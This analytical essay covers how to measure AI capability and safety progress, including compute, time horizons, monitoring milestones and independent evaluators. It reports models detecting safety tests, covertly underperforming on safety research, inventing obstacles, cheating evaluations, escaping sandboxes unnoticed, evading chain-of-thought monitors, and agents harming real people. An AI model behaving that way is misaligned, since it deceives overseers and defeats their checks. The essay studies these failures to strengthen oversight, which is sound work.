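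The most capable models are not always the worst behaved. In Anthropic's automated alignment tests, where lower scores are better, four recent Claude models ranged from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. But a capability limit makes sense even if more capable models do behave better, because a capable model that rarely misbehaves can still do more harm than a weak one that often does.

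### What an index shows inside a company

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and Kaplan published the scores on 4 December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists those of the latest models:

| Claude model | Score |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 (released) | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 (released) | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 186.3 |

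Anthropic would have passed a hypothetical limit of 180 internally in September, while every Claude model available to the public would still be below it. The November model, the strongest that Anthropic is using internally, is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, a larger gap than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An outsider who tested only released models would therefore not find that the limit had been passed.

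Kaplan thinks an index is harder to game than loss. No customer pays for low loss, so a developer can make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business. To lower its score on an index, the developer has to make its product worse, which customers will notice, or misreport the result, which an auditor may catch.

This is a good argument for models on sale, but less convincing for internal ones, which have no customers. A company could give its staff a model with excellent tools and test the same model with poor ones. Set-ups already differ in Anthropic's scores. The company tested Claude models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the publicly available one, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 176.4 is not strictly comparable with the Claude scores. An auditor should test a model with the same tools as the company's own researchers use, and at least as much computing power.

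An index also can't be measured reliably until late in development, because a base model straight out of pretraining can't do most of the tests well. A developer has to give it some reinforcement learning first, or else forecast its strength from its loss, as Kaplan suggests.

### Task time horizons

METR introduced a measure in March 2025 that is easier to picture. It uses the time that skilled people need for a task as the measure of its difficulty:

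1. People with the right expertise attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long the successful ones take.
2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The mathematics is nearly the same as for an index, except that human time sets the difficulty:

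chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

H is the horizon, t is the human time for the task, and b is the steepness of the curve. A model with a horizon of 5 hours and a b of 0.6 would succeed at about 77% of tasks that take people 1.25 hours, and at about 23% of those that take 20 hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be only a few minutes.

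Time horizons measure some dangers quite well. A model that can carry out a week of research or hacking without help is more worrying than one that needs a person's help every half hour. But the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time can understate the danger, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR earlier estimated that models' horizons doubled every seven months. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones, and its estimate rose to about tenfold a year. The same article predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but by November it had not. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, and says that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

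Developers can extrapolate the trend to models they have not yet trained. METR did this in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, using capability trends to judge the risk from further development over the next six months. Its judgment assumed that the trend would not break. That assumption matters because a horizon grows 1.8-fold in six months if it doubles every seven months, but 3.2-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

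### How exact is a time horizon?

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human completion times used to calculate the horizons. METR had treated these times as exact, although some came from only a few people and others were guesses for tasks that nobody had completed. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the normal difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 25 hours could really be 11 or 58 hours.

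This suggests that horizons are better suited to limiting the rate of progress than to setting a fixed limit. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally easy for the systems. Going from a horizon of three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, so the problem may be small for current models. It could return at task lengths for which there are still few tasks.

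METR published its latest results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which are closer to what researchers do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

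Models are close to solving all the available tasks whose answers a computer can check. They are still weaker than people at work whose quality takes judgement to recognise, but testing them on it is slow and the results depend on who does the grading. Research needs both kinds of ability, so a horizon based on checkable tasks could make a model look closer to replacing researchers than it is, and later fail to show when its judgement has caught up.

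### When the tests run out

To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer needs a test that the model fails but a model at the threshold would pass. Once the model passes every available test, the developer can't tell whether it is over the threshold or the tests were too easy.

On the easy test in the index example, a model with a capability of 170 should score 98.2% and one with 190 should score 99.8%. That 20-point gap in capability is as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but a few badly written questions would be enough to hide it.

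Models quickly reach the top of what a test can measure. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the test's range fifteen months later. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, which is near the most METR could measure without new tasks.

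The uncertainty in a model's measured time horizon becomes too large for a limit to work long before the model passes every test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model would probably have been below a 40-hour limit, but the tests could not rule out that it was well above it.

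A condition therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to the best estimate or to the top of the interval. If it applies to the best estimate, poor tests make it easier to continue, and a developer has little reason to pay for better ones. If it applies to the top of the interval, the developer may have to stop because of a gap in the evidence, but it can close that gap by funding harder tests. The second rule is better for severe risks, though it would be expensive and would sometimes stop a harmless model.

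Even Northgate's simple condition has this problem. Its model completed 128 of 200 tasks, or 64%, which is above the limit of 60%. But if those tasks are a random sample of AI research, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 71%, so the model's true rate could be below the limit. Still, 60% is a sensible limit because a test measures best in the middle of its range, and a limit of 98% would be too near the top for the test to show whether a model had passed it.

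New tests take time to prepare. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 40-hour tasks takes 4,000 hours of skilled work, not counting the time to write the tasks. If a developer finishes a new model every two months, the tests may be out of date before they are ready.

Expert opinion can fill some of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 had maxed out the tests that Anthropic used to show that earlier models were below its next threshold, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher there. They said no. They may well have been right, and they knew the work better than any test-writer. But they worked for the company whose model they were judging, and outsiders can't rerun an opinion the way they can rerun a test.

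### Measuring the research itself

Instead of testing models, one can look at how the company builds them. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three measurements and published a snapshot of its own, which Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, covered at the time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes them as:

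- how much of its AI research and development AI does, as opposed to people
- how well the company can oversee the actions of AI agents on its systems, and intervene in them
- how it divides its computing power

These numbers are available continuously, so nobody has to wait for a model to finish training. They also track recursive self-improvement more directly than tests of finished models do. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

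The share of research that AI does can be misleading, however. Suppose AI does its part of the work ten times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their old speed:

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times |

Most of the acceleration comes when AI does nearly all the work and people no longer slow down the rest. A limit on AI's share of the work would therefore need small steps above 90%, where small errors in counting also matter most. The share also depends on what counts as work. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, but writing code is a fifth of the job, AI does 18% of the work and the project goes only 1.2 times as fast.

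A limit on how a company allocates its compute could cover some of what a threshold on single runs misses, such as experiments and the production of training data. But someone has to sort the jobs into categories. A run that teaches a model to find security flaws could count as safety work or as capabilities work, and a company under a limit would have a reason to choose the more convenient label.

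Oversight of agents differs from the other measures because a high score is good. Oversight therefore makes more sense as a condition for passing a limit than as the limit itself.

### Why acceleration is hard to define

AI R&D acceleration seems the most relevant measure, since it is what makes a testing schedule fail. It is also the hardest to define, because it compares the actual speed of research with the speed it would have had without AI, which nobody can observe.

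Researchers used to measure this by timing people on tasks with and without AI. METR (2026) found that this method was becoming unreliable, partly because many developers now run several agents at once. Suppose an engineer at Northgate needs two hours to do a task alone. With AI, each task takes three hours from start to finish, but four run at the same time. Timing each task would suggest that AI slows the engineer down, even though the engineer finishes about 2.7 times as many tasks per hour with it. METR is exploring other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

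Even the second figure does not show how much faster models are improving, because the extra tasks may be less important, or the results may have to wait for chips. Access to a company's internal data does not remove the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

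Acceleration is probably more useful as a warning than as a limit. If estimates range from one and a half to three times the normal speed, a rule that applies at exactly two will lead to disputes, but even the low estimate is a good reason to test more often. A developer could also agree to a stricter limit on its models' capabilities whenever the plausible range includes a doubling, without having to settle on one figure first.

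The measures suit different purposes. Compute can determine which developers a rule covers. When a run pauses because it has reached a limit on loss, an index or time horizon could supply some of the tests. Tests for specific dangers are still necessary, because none of the general measures would reveal a model that is average at most things but excellent at one harmful thing.

| Measure | Does it track danger? | Can a developer know it before training ends? | Can a developer game it? | Can an outsider check it? |
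|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Poorly, and less well as algorithms improve | Yes, before the run starts | Yes, by moving work outside the final run | Yes, with access to plans and computer records |
| Pretraining loss | Partly; it misses reinforcement learning | Yes, during pretraining | Yes, but altering the model or test leaves evidence | Yes, with access to the model and a secret common text |
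| Capability index | Fairly well for general ability, poorly for single dangerous skills | Only by forecasting or testing an unfinished model | Yes, by testing with poor tools | Yes, with access to internal models and the company's best tools |
| Task time horizon | Well for long tasks with checkable answers, less well for judgement | Only by forecasting or testing an unfinished model | Yes, by testing with poor tools | Yes, but long tasks are expensive and scarce |
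| AI's share of research | Well for self-improvement, poorly for misuse | Yes, continuously | Yes, by changing what counts as work | Only from inside the company |
| Oversight of agents | It tracks protection, not capability | Yes, continuously | Yes, by choosing easy cases to monitor | Only from inside the company |
| Allocation of compute | Partly; it tracks effort, not results | Yes, continuously | Yes, by relabelling work | Mostly from inside the company |
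| AI R&D acceleration | Well for self-improvement, if the estimate is right | Yes, but only as a wide range | Yes, by choosing a favourable definition | Only from inside, and with much uncertainty |

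## What would show that safety work has advanced enough to continue?

No single test can yet show that safety work has advanced enough for AI development to continue. Developers can measure a model's capability by giving it harder tasks, but its safety depends on what it would do in situations nobody has tried. The main candidates for a safety milestone are a safety case that outsiders have reviewed, a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning, measured reductions in known failures, and evidence from a model's internal workings. Each would be useful, but a model could meet any one of them and still be dangerous. Monitoring, which developers rely on heavily, is also getting harder as models improve.

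### Why safety has no agreed scale

A capability index works because a model that does well on one capability test usually does well on the others, but safety test results don't correlate in this way. A model can become harder to jailbreak and also more likely to cheat at its tasks, and nobody knows how much jailbreak resistance would make up for the extra cheating. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) warn in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that fixing one alignment failure can make another worse.

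How much safety is enough also depends on the model. A monitoring score that is good enough for one model could be far too low for its successor if the successor attempts sabotage more often. Northgate's monitoring system catches 96 of 100 acts of sabotage. If the company's agents do 100,000 tasks a week and attempt sabotage in one task in a million, the system will miss an attempt about once in five years. If they attempt it in one task in a hundred, the system will miss about 40 attempts a week.

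Testing can't easily rule out rare failures either. If a model behaves well in 3,000 tests in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 tasks. At Northgate, that could still mean 100 incidents a week.

Developers don't yet have a professional standard to use, so any developer that wants a milestone has to write its own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in October that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes first working out good practice with developers, which could later inform formal standards.

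### Tests that a model can recognise

OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without writing anything about it.

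A pass is much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks Northgate's model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, while a dangerous one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and always passes if it does.

| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that has passed is dangerous |
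|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 17% |
| Half the time | 60% | 39% |
| 80% of the time | 84% | 47% |
| Always | 100% | 51% |

In the top row, a pass cuts the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 17%. In the bottom row, a pass gives the evaluator no useful information, because a dangerous model that always recognises the test never fails it. In the other three rows, a failure raises the estimate to between 76% and 94%. A failed test can therefore be a good reason to stop a model even where a pass is a poor reason to let it continue.

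More realistic tests would help, since inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents look for misbehaviour. Behaviour during real work is better evidence than behaviour in a test, because there is no test to recognise, but ordinary work may never offer the rare opportunity to misbehave that evaluators worry about most. A milestone could also cap the signs of test awareness, although this only works while a model's awareness leaves signs. Chen and colleagues applied such a cap in some of their experiments by rejecting any training method that increased these signs.

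### A reviewed safety case

A safety case can combine weak pieces of evidence into a stronger argument. Northgate might argue that its model rarely attempts sabotage, that monitoring would catch most attempts, and that a person must approve any change to training code, which limits the damage from attempts that monitoring misses. Outside reviewers then look for flaws in each step.

A case like this would be most convincing if the reviewers had enough time and access to find flaws, and if Northgate published any objections it could not answer. The case should also state in advance what would invalidate it, such as the monitoring system's score falling below 95%. Otherwise, Northgate could keep relying on a case that held for one model when it moves to the next.

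The most likely way for a safety case to mislead is for its parts to fail together. If two monitors each miss 5% of sabotage and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 0.25%. If both depend on the model's written reasoning, they may miss the same 5%. This concern applies to OpenAI, whose *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases.

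Someone also has to decide when a case is good enough. In November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which its framework calls for a halt until the company knows what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI released both models with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. It may well have done the work the framework requires, but the framework doesn't define "adequate" numerically, so the release alone doesn't show outsiders what standard the safeguards met.

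### A replacement for reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their intermediate steps, or chain of thought, before they act or answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read these steps as well as check the actions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that doing both works better than checking actions alone, and that monitoring works fairly well on most frontier models.

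In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could weaken. AISI then tracked the problem in its tests of unreleased models. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

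凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Silent reasoning of this kind leaves a monitor less to read. Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this without being told to.

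AISI also told models to try to leave simulated sandboxes (closed-off test environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% overall. These results don't predict what the released model would do, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Still, they show that a monitor good enough for one generation may not be good enough for the next. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

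In their November study, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the causes using two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning. Lower pretraining loss and some architectural changes improved reasoning without writing. RL and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

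This strengthens the case for pairing a limit on pretraining loss with a monitoring milestone, as Pachocki's common-limits proposal does, because lower loss itself makes this kind of monitoring less useful. It also shows that a limit on loss alone would not be enough, since RL could keep weakening monitoring while loss stayed the same.

The evidence goes out of date quickly. OpenAI had earlier found that models were poor at controlling their reasoning and that further training after pretraining made them worse at it, which it called good news. The November study found that RL can make them better at it. Developers should therefore have to meet any monitoring milestone again with each new model.

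A convincing replacement would let harmless work through and catch planted misbehaviour about as well without informative written reasoning as today's monitors do with it. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for a score called g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it correctly passes. A system that catches 96% of sabotage but flags half of all harmless work scores 0.96 × 0.50 = 0.48. If it flags only 5% of harmless work, it scores 0.91. Northgate's condition ignores false alarms, so a system that flagged everything would meet it.

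How much a better score shows depends on who plants the misbehaviour, because people may think only of sabotage they would know how to spot. The test also has to use a model close to the limit, because success on a much weaker one is little evidence about the models that come next.

### Measured reductions in known failures

Reductions in known failures are the easiest milestone to measure. One such failure is a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find one rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But AISI could still get around the safeguards of every system it tested, so a milestone needs a required level as well as a required improvement.

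A fall in the number of detected failures can also mean that the detector has got worse. When AISI counted how often models tried to cheat in its tests, it described the results as lower bounds because its monitor might have missed some attempts. Suppose Northgate's detected incidents fall from 50 a month to 25, while the share that its monitor catches falls from 80% to 40%. The true number of incidents has stayed at about 62 a month.

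Unchanged scores are hard to interpret for a similar reason. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, though it more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz takes unchanged scores as a sign that safety work is falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and models to become harder to align. The scores alone can't prove that he is right, but his concern is a good reason to require improvement before a developer proceeds with a more capable model.

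A developer can also pass by luck. If Northgate's monitoring system really catches 92% of sabotage, it has an 18% chance of catching at least 95 of 100 planted acts. With three tries, it has a 45% chance of passing at least once. The condition should limit retakes or use a larger test each time.

Chen and colleagues used a scoring method that avoids another problem, which is that a big gain on one test can hide a lack of progress on others. For each test they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a training method had closed:

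share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They then took the geometric mean across tests. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 5% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 45%, but the geometric mean is 27%. If the method makes no progress on one test, the geometric mean is zero. They also kept one test hidden until the end. A milestone that used both the geometric mean and a hidden test would be harder to meet by training for the tests.

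### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability research studies a model's internal calculations to work out how it reaches its answers. If these methods worked reliably, test awareness would be less of a problem, because evaluators could look for an intention to deceive without waiting for the model to act on it.

One way to test such methods is an auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal and another team tries to find it. Northgate could require auditors to identify the hidden goal in 19 of 20 such models, and to report no hidden goal in at least 19 of 20 ordinary ones. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) includes auditing games among the safety tasks whose results anyone can check.

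Success would show that the auditors can find goals that people have planted. Goals that arise by accident during training may look different inside the model, and the auditors would have no known answer to check their findings against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) points out that detecting deception depends on correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to a model, which is difficult. An apparent sign of lying might instead be a sign of writing fiction.

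Developers could also make the evidence unreliable by training a model until the auditors' tools no longer find anything, which might remove a bad goal or only make it harder to detect. A company should keep the tools it uses to assess a milestone out of training. For now, interpretability probably makes more sense as one part of a safety case than as a separate milestone.

### Can AI speed up the safety work?

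If AI speeds up capability research but not safety research, every safety milestone will fall further behind capabilities. The most encouraging evidence comes from an August study by Chen and colleagues, who gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one alignment failure at a time to fix. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and obeying jailbreaks. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tested it on a small open-weight model, using one chip for about 30 minutes. It then saw its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

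The best methods reduced all ten failures, did better than the untrained models on the hidden tests, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck could have played a larger part in it.

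In another experiment, closer to what a developer would need, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%. The released version, which had been through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would last through long RL training on other tasks.

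The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, they resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

People already knew how to measure all ten failures. As frmsaul argues, people still have to choose which numbers are worth improving, and some questions are hard to reduce to a number, such as whether a technique will keep working on smarter models. That is the question a developer most needs to answer before it passes a limit.

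Baig and colleagues tested how well models judge which research is worth doing, which is one part of this harder work. Experienced researchers scored safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one was clearly preferred. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

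With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is at the edge of what guessing could produce. But the test may understate what models can do. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the human judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and also thought Fable had used too little text to reach a considered opinion. The human preferences could be wrong too, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

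*SoundnessBench* (2026) found a related weakness in how models judge machine learning research more generally. Models approved 91% of the proposals that experts considered sound but also tended to approve unsound ones, which would make them poor judges of a safety case.

OpenAI found a problem with effort as well as judgement. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles in safety research. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) compared matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

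The drop was associated with ethical doubts that the model expressed. Some tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, could look harmful out of context. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them, but the model instead did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during RL, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

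If agents like this did most of the safety research during a delay, the delay would be worth less. At 10 items instead of 16, they would take six weeks to do what they could have done in less than four. A simple way to check whether a model is doing less than it can is to give it the same task under two descriptions, and any milestone that depends on research done by AI should include this check.

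### What does extra time buy?

The argument for pacing assumes that safety work can progress while capability stays roughly constant. This assumption would be false if safety researchers mainly lacked ideas, or needed more capable models to study. Pachocki's point that alignment and general progress have mostly been intertwined is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

Chen and colleagues' results are evidence that alignment can be improved without a new generation of AI, at least for failures that people can measure. Sonnet 5 made a stronger model better aligned within days. There is much less evidence either way for failures that people can't yet measure.

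Extra time has also improved safety when the work was engineering and people knew what they had to fix. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken action against real people. It paused its highest-risk tests and said it would not resume them until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designed the tests. By 1 October it had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But completing a planned set of fixes doesn't prove that they were the right ones, since OpenAI's agents escaped a second time after the company had improved its security.

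How much researchers can learn during a delay depends on how quickly they get results from each attempt. Anthropic has delayed pretraining for six weeks, long enough for a single chip to run about 2,000 half-hour experiments one after another. But Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days. If each fix takes a week to test, researchers can learn from only six rounds of experiments in that time. More chips would let them test more fixes in each round, but wouldn't make the rounds shorter. Alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

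A developer could test whether a delay had helped by keeping a copy of its current model and a hidden set of planted sabotage. Suppose Northgate's monitoring system catches 81 of 100 acts by the current model when the delay begins. After the delay, Northgate tries the improved system on the same model, and then on the successor under close supervision:

| Caught on the current model | Caught on the successor | What follows |
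|---|---|---|
| 82 | 70 | The delay bought almost no safety |
| 96 | 80 | The delay made the current model safer, but the gain did not carry over |
| 96 | 94 | The delay bought safety that mostly lasted |

Results like those in the top row, repeated over several delays, would be strong evidence that safety work is not short of time. The middle row would suggest that Northgate should take smaller steps in capability, because waiting longer at the current level would not solve the problem. Companies that have kept their older models could run the same comparison on past generations now, before any limit applies.

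## Who would check the developers, and what have outside evaluators found?

Most outside checks of frontier developers happen because the developer agreed to them. METR, the nonprofit that has had the most access to the companies, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that a public report by the company had understated this. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR had no power to stop any work at the company.

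### Who does the checking

METR tests frontier models, reviews companies' risk reports and tries to defeat the systems that monitor their AI agents. METR's *Updates* lists work of all three kinds from 2026, including tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. METR does not accept payment from the companies it examines, but they give it access and let it use their models for free. METR has about 35 staff, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026).

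Governments have their own evaluators. The UK's AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't depend on AI companies for money, but it needs their cooperation to test models before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, also tests models under voluntary agreements. A new government can change an evaluator's priorities. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed CAISI, which had been called the AI Safety Institute, and directed it more towards national security and competitiveness.

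Private firms are starting to do this work too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture, a consultancy, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as evaluators alongside METR. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. A large consultancy can supply far more people than a nonprofit, but it may also do business with the companies it examines or with their customers. Independence rules for financial auditors are meant to prevent this kind of conflict.

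### What an evaluator needs

Skilled people are probably the hardest thing to find. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to answer one main question. To do the same work continuously at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, METR would need twelve or thirteen people, about a third of its staff. It would need more people to test the models for dangerous abilities and to write new tests as the old ones become too easy.

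Money seems to be less of a problem, at least for METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is a large sum for a nonprofit, but Anthropic spent roughly $100 million a day on computing between July and September. An evaluator that paid for its own computing could not test models with anything close to the computing power the company uses. The companies' free tokens help, but they also let a company decide how much testing its evaluator can do. A public fund, or a compulsory levy on developers distributed by someone else, would give evaluators the same resources without that dependence.

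Evaluators also need good security, because an organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May METR saw attackers probing its systems. They tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information but called both incidents near-misses. Tests can also cause harm. AISI found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people.

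Evaluators also need enough time before a decision. An eleven-week assessment would not fit into Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, or even a 60-day one. METR published its review of the risks from Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, after the company had built stronger ones. For a condition to hold a model back, evaluators would need to be inside the company already, with their tests ready and methods agreed.

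Finally, evaluators need to hear about accidents. In July 2026 METR set out the questions that outside investigators should answer after an AI agent misbehaves, and the access they might need. In August it published its own investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. The company could hardly have hidden that attack, because it had outside victims, but incidents that stay inside a company are easier to miss. An engineer at Northgate who sees the 64% model writing training code should be able to tell the evaluator directly, without asking a manager who wants the next model finished.

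### What each level of access can verify

How much an evaluator can check depends on what the company lets it see:

| Access | What the evaluator can verify | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| The released product | How easily users can get harmful help from it | What stronger internal models can do |
| A model before release, with its written reasoning and with some safeguards off | What that version of the model can do | How staff use it, or whether they have a stronger one |
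| Unredacted documents, written answers and interviews | Whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions | Whether the evidence is accurate and complete |
| Continuing, employee-like access to staff, code and logs | Which models did which work, and when | Anything the company does outside the systems it has opened |

Most of the conditions discussed so far concern training and internal use, so testing a product through its public interface is not enough to check them. Such testing may be enough for a small update to a model that evaluators already know.

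Even a test before release depends partly on what the company tells the evaluator. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to answer an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. It concluded that this was unlikely, though it caught the model cheating many times. METR could look for cheating itself, but it needed OpenAI's help to check for some other causes of misleading results.

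Later in 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to sabotage anything important. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, gave written answers, and let METR interview staff. This let METR check whether the argument held together and whether the redactions hid anything important. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

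Employee-like access makes evaluations harder to game, mainly because evaluators can choose what to look at. Suppose Northgate has promised not to use its 64% model to work on the model's successor, and secretly breaks the promise in 1% of its training and research jobs. An evaluator who picks 300 jobs at random from the company's logs has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If Northgate picks the 300 jobs, the evaluator will probably find none and learn very little.

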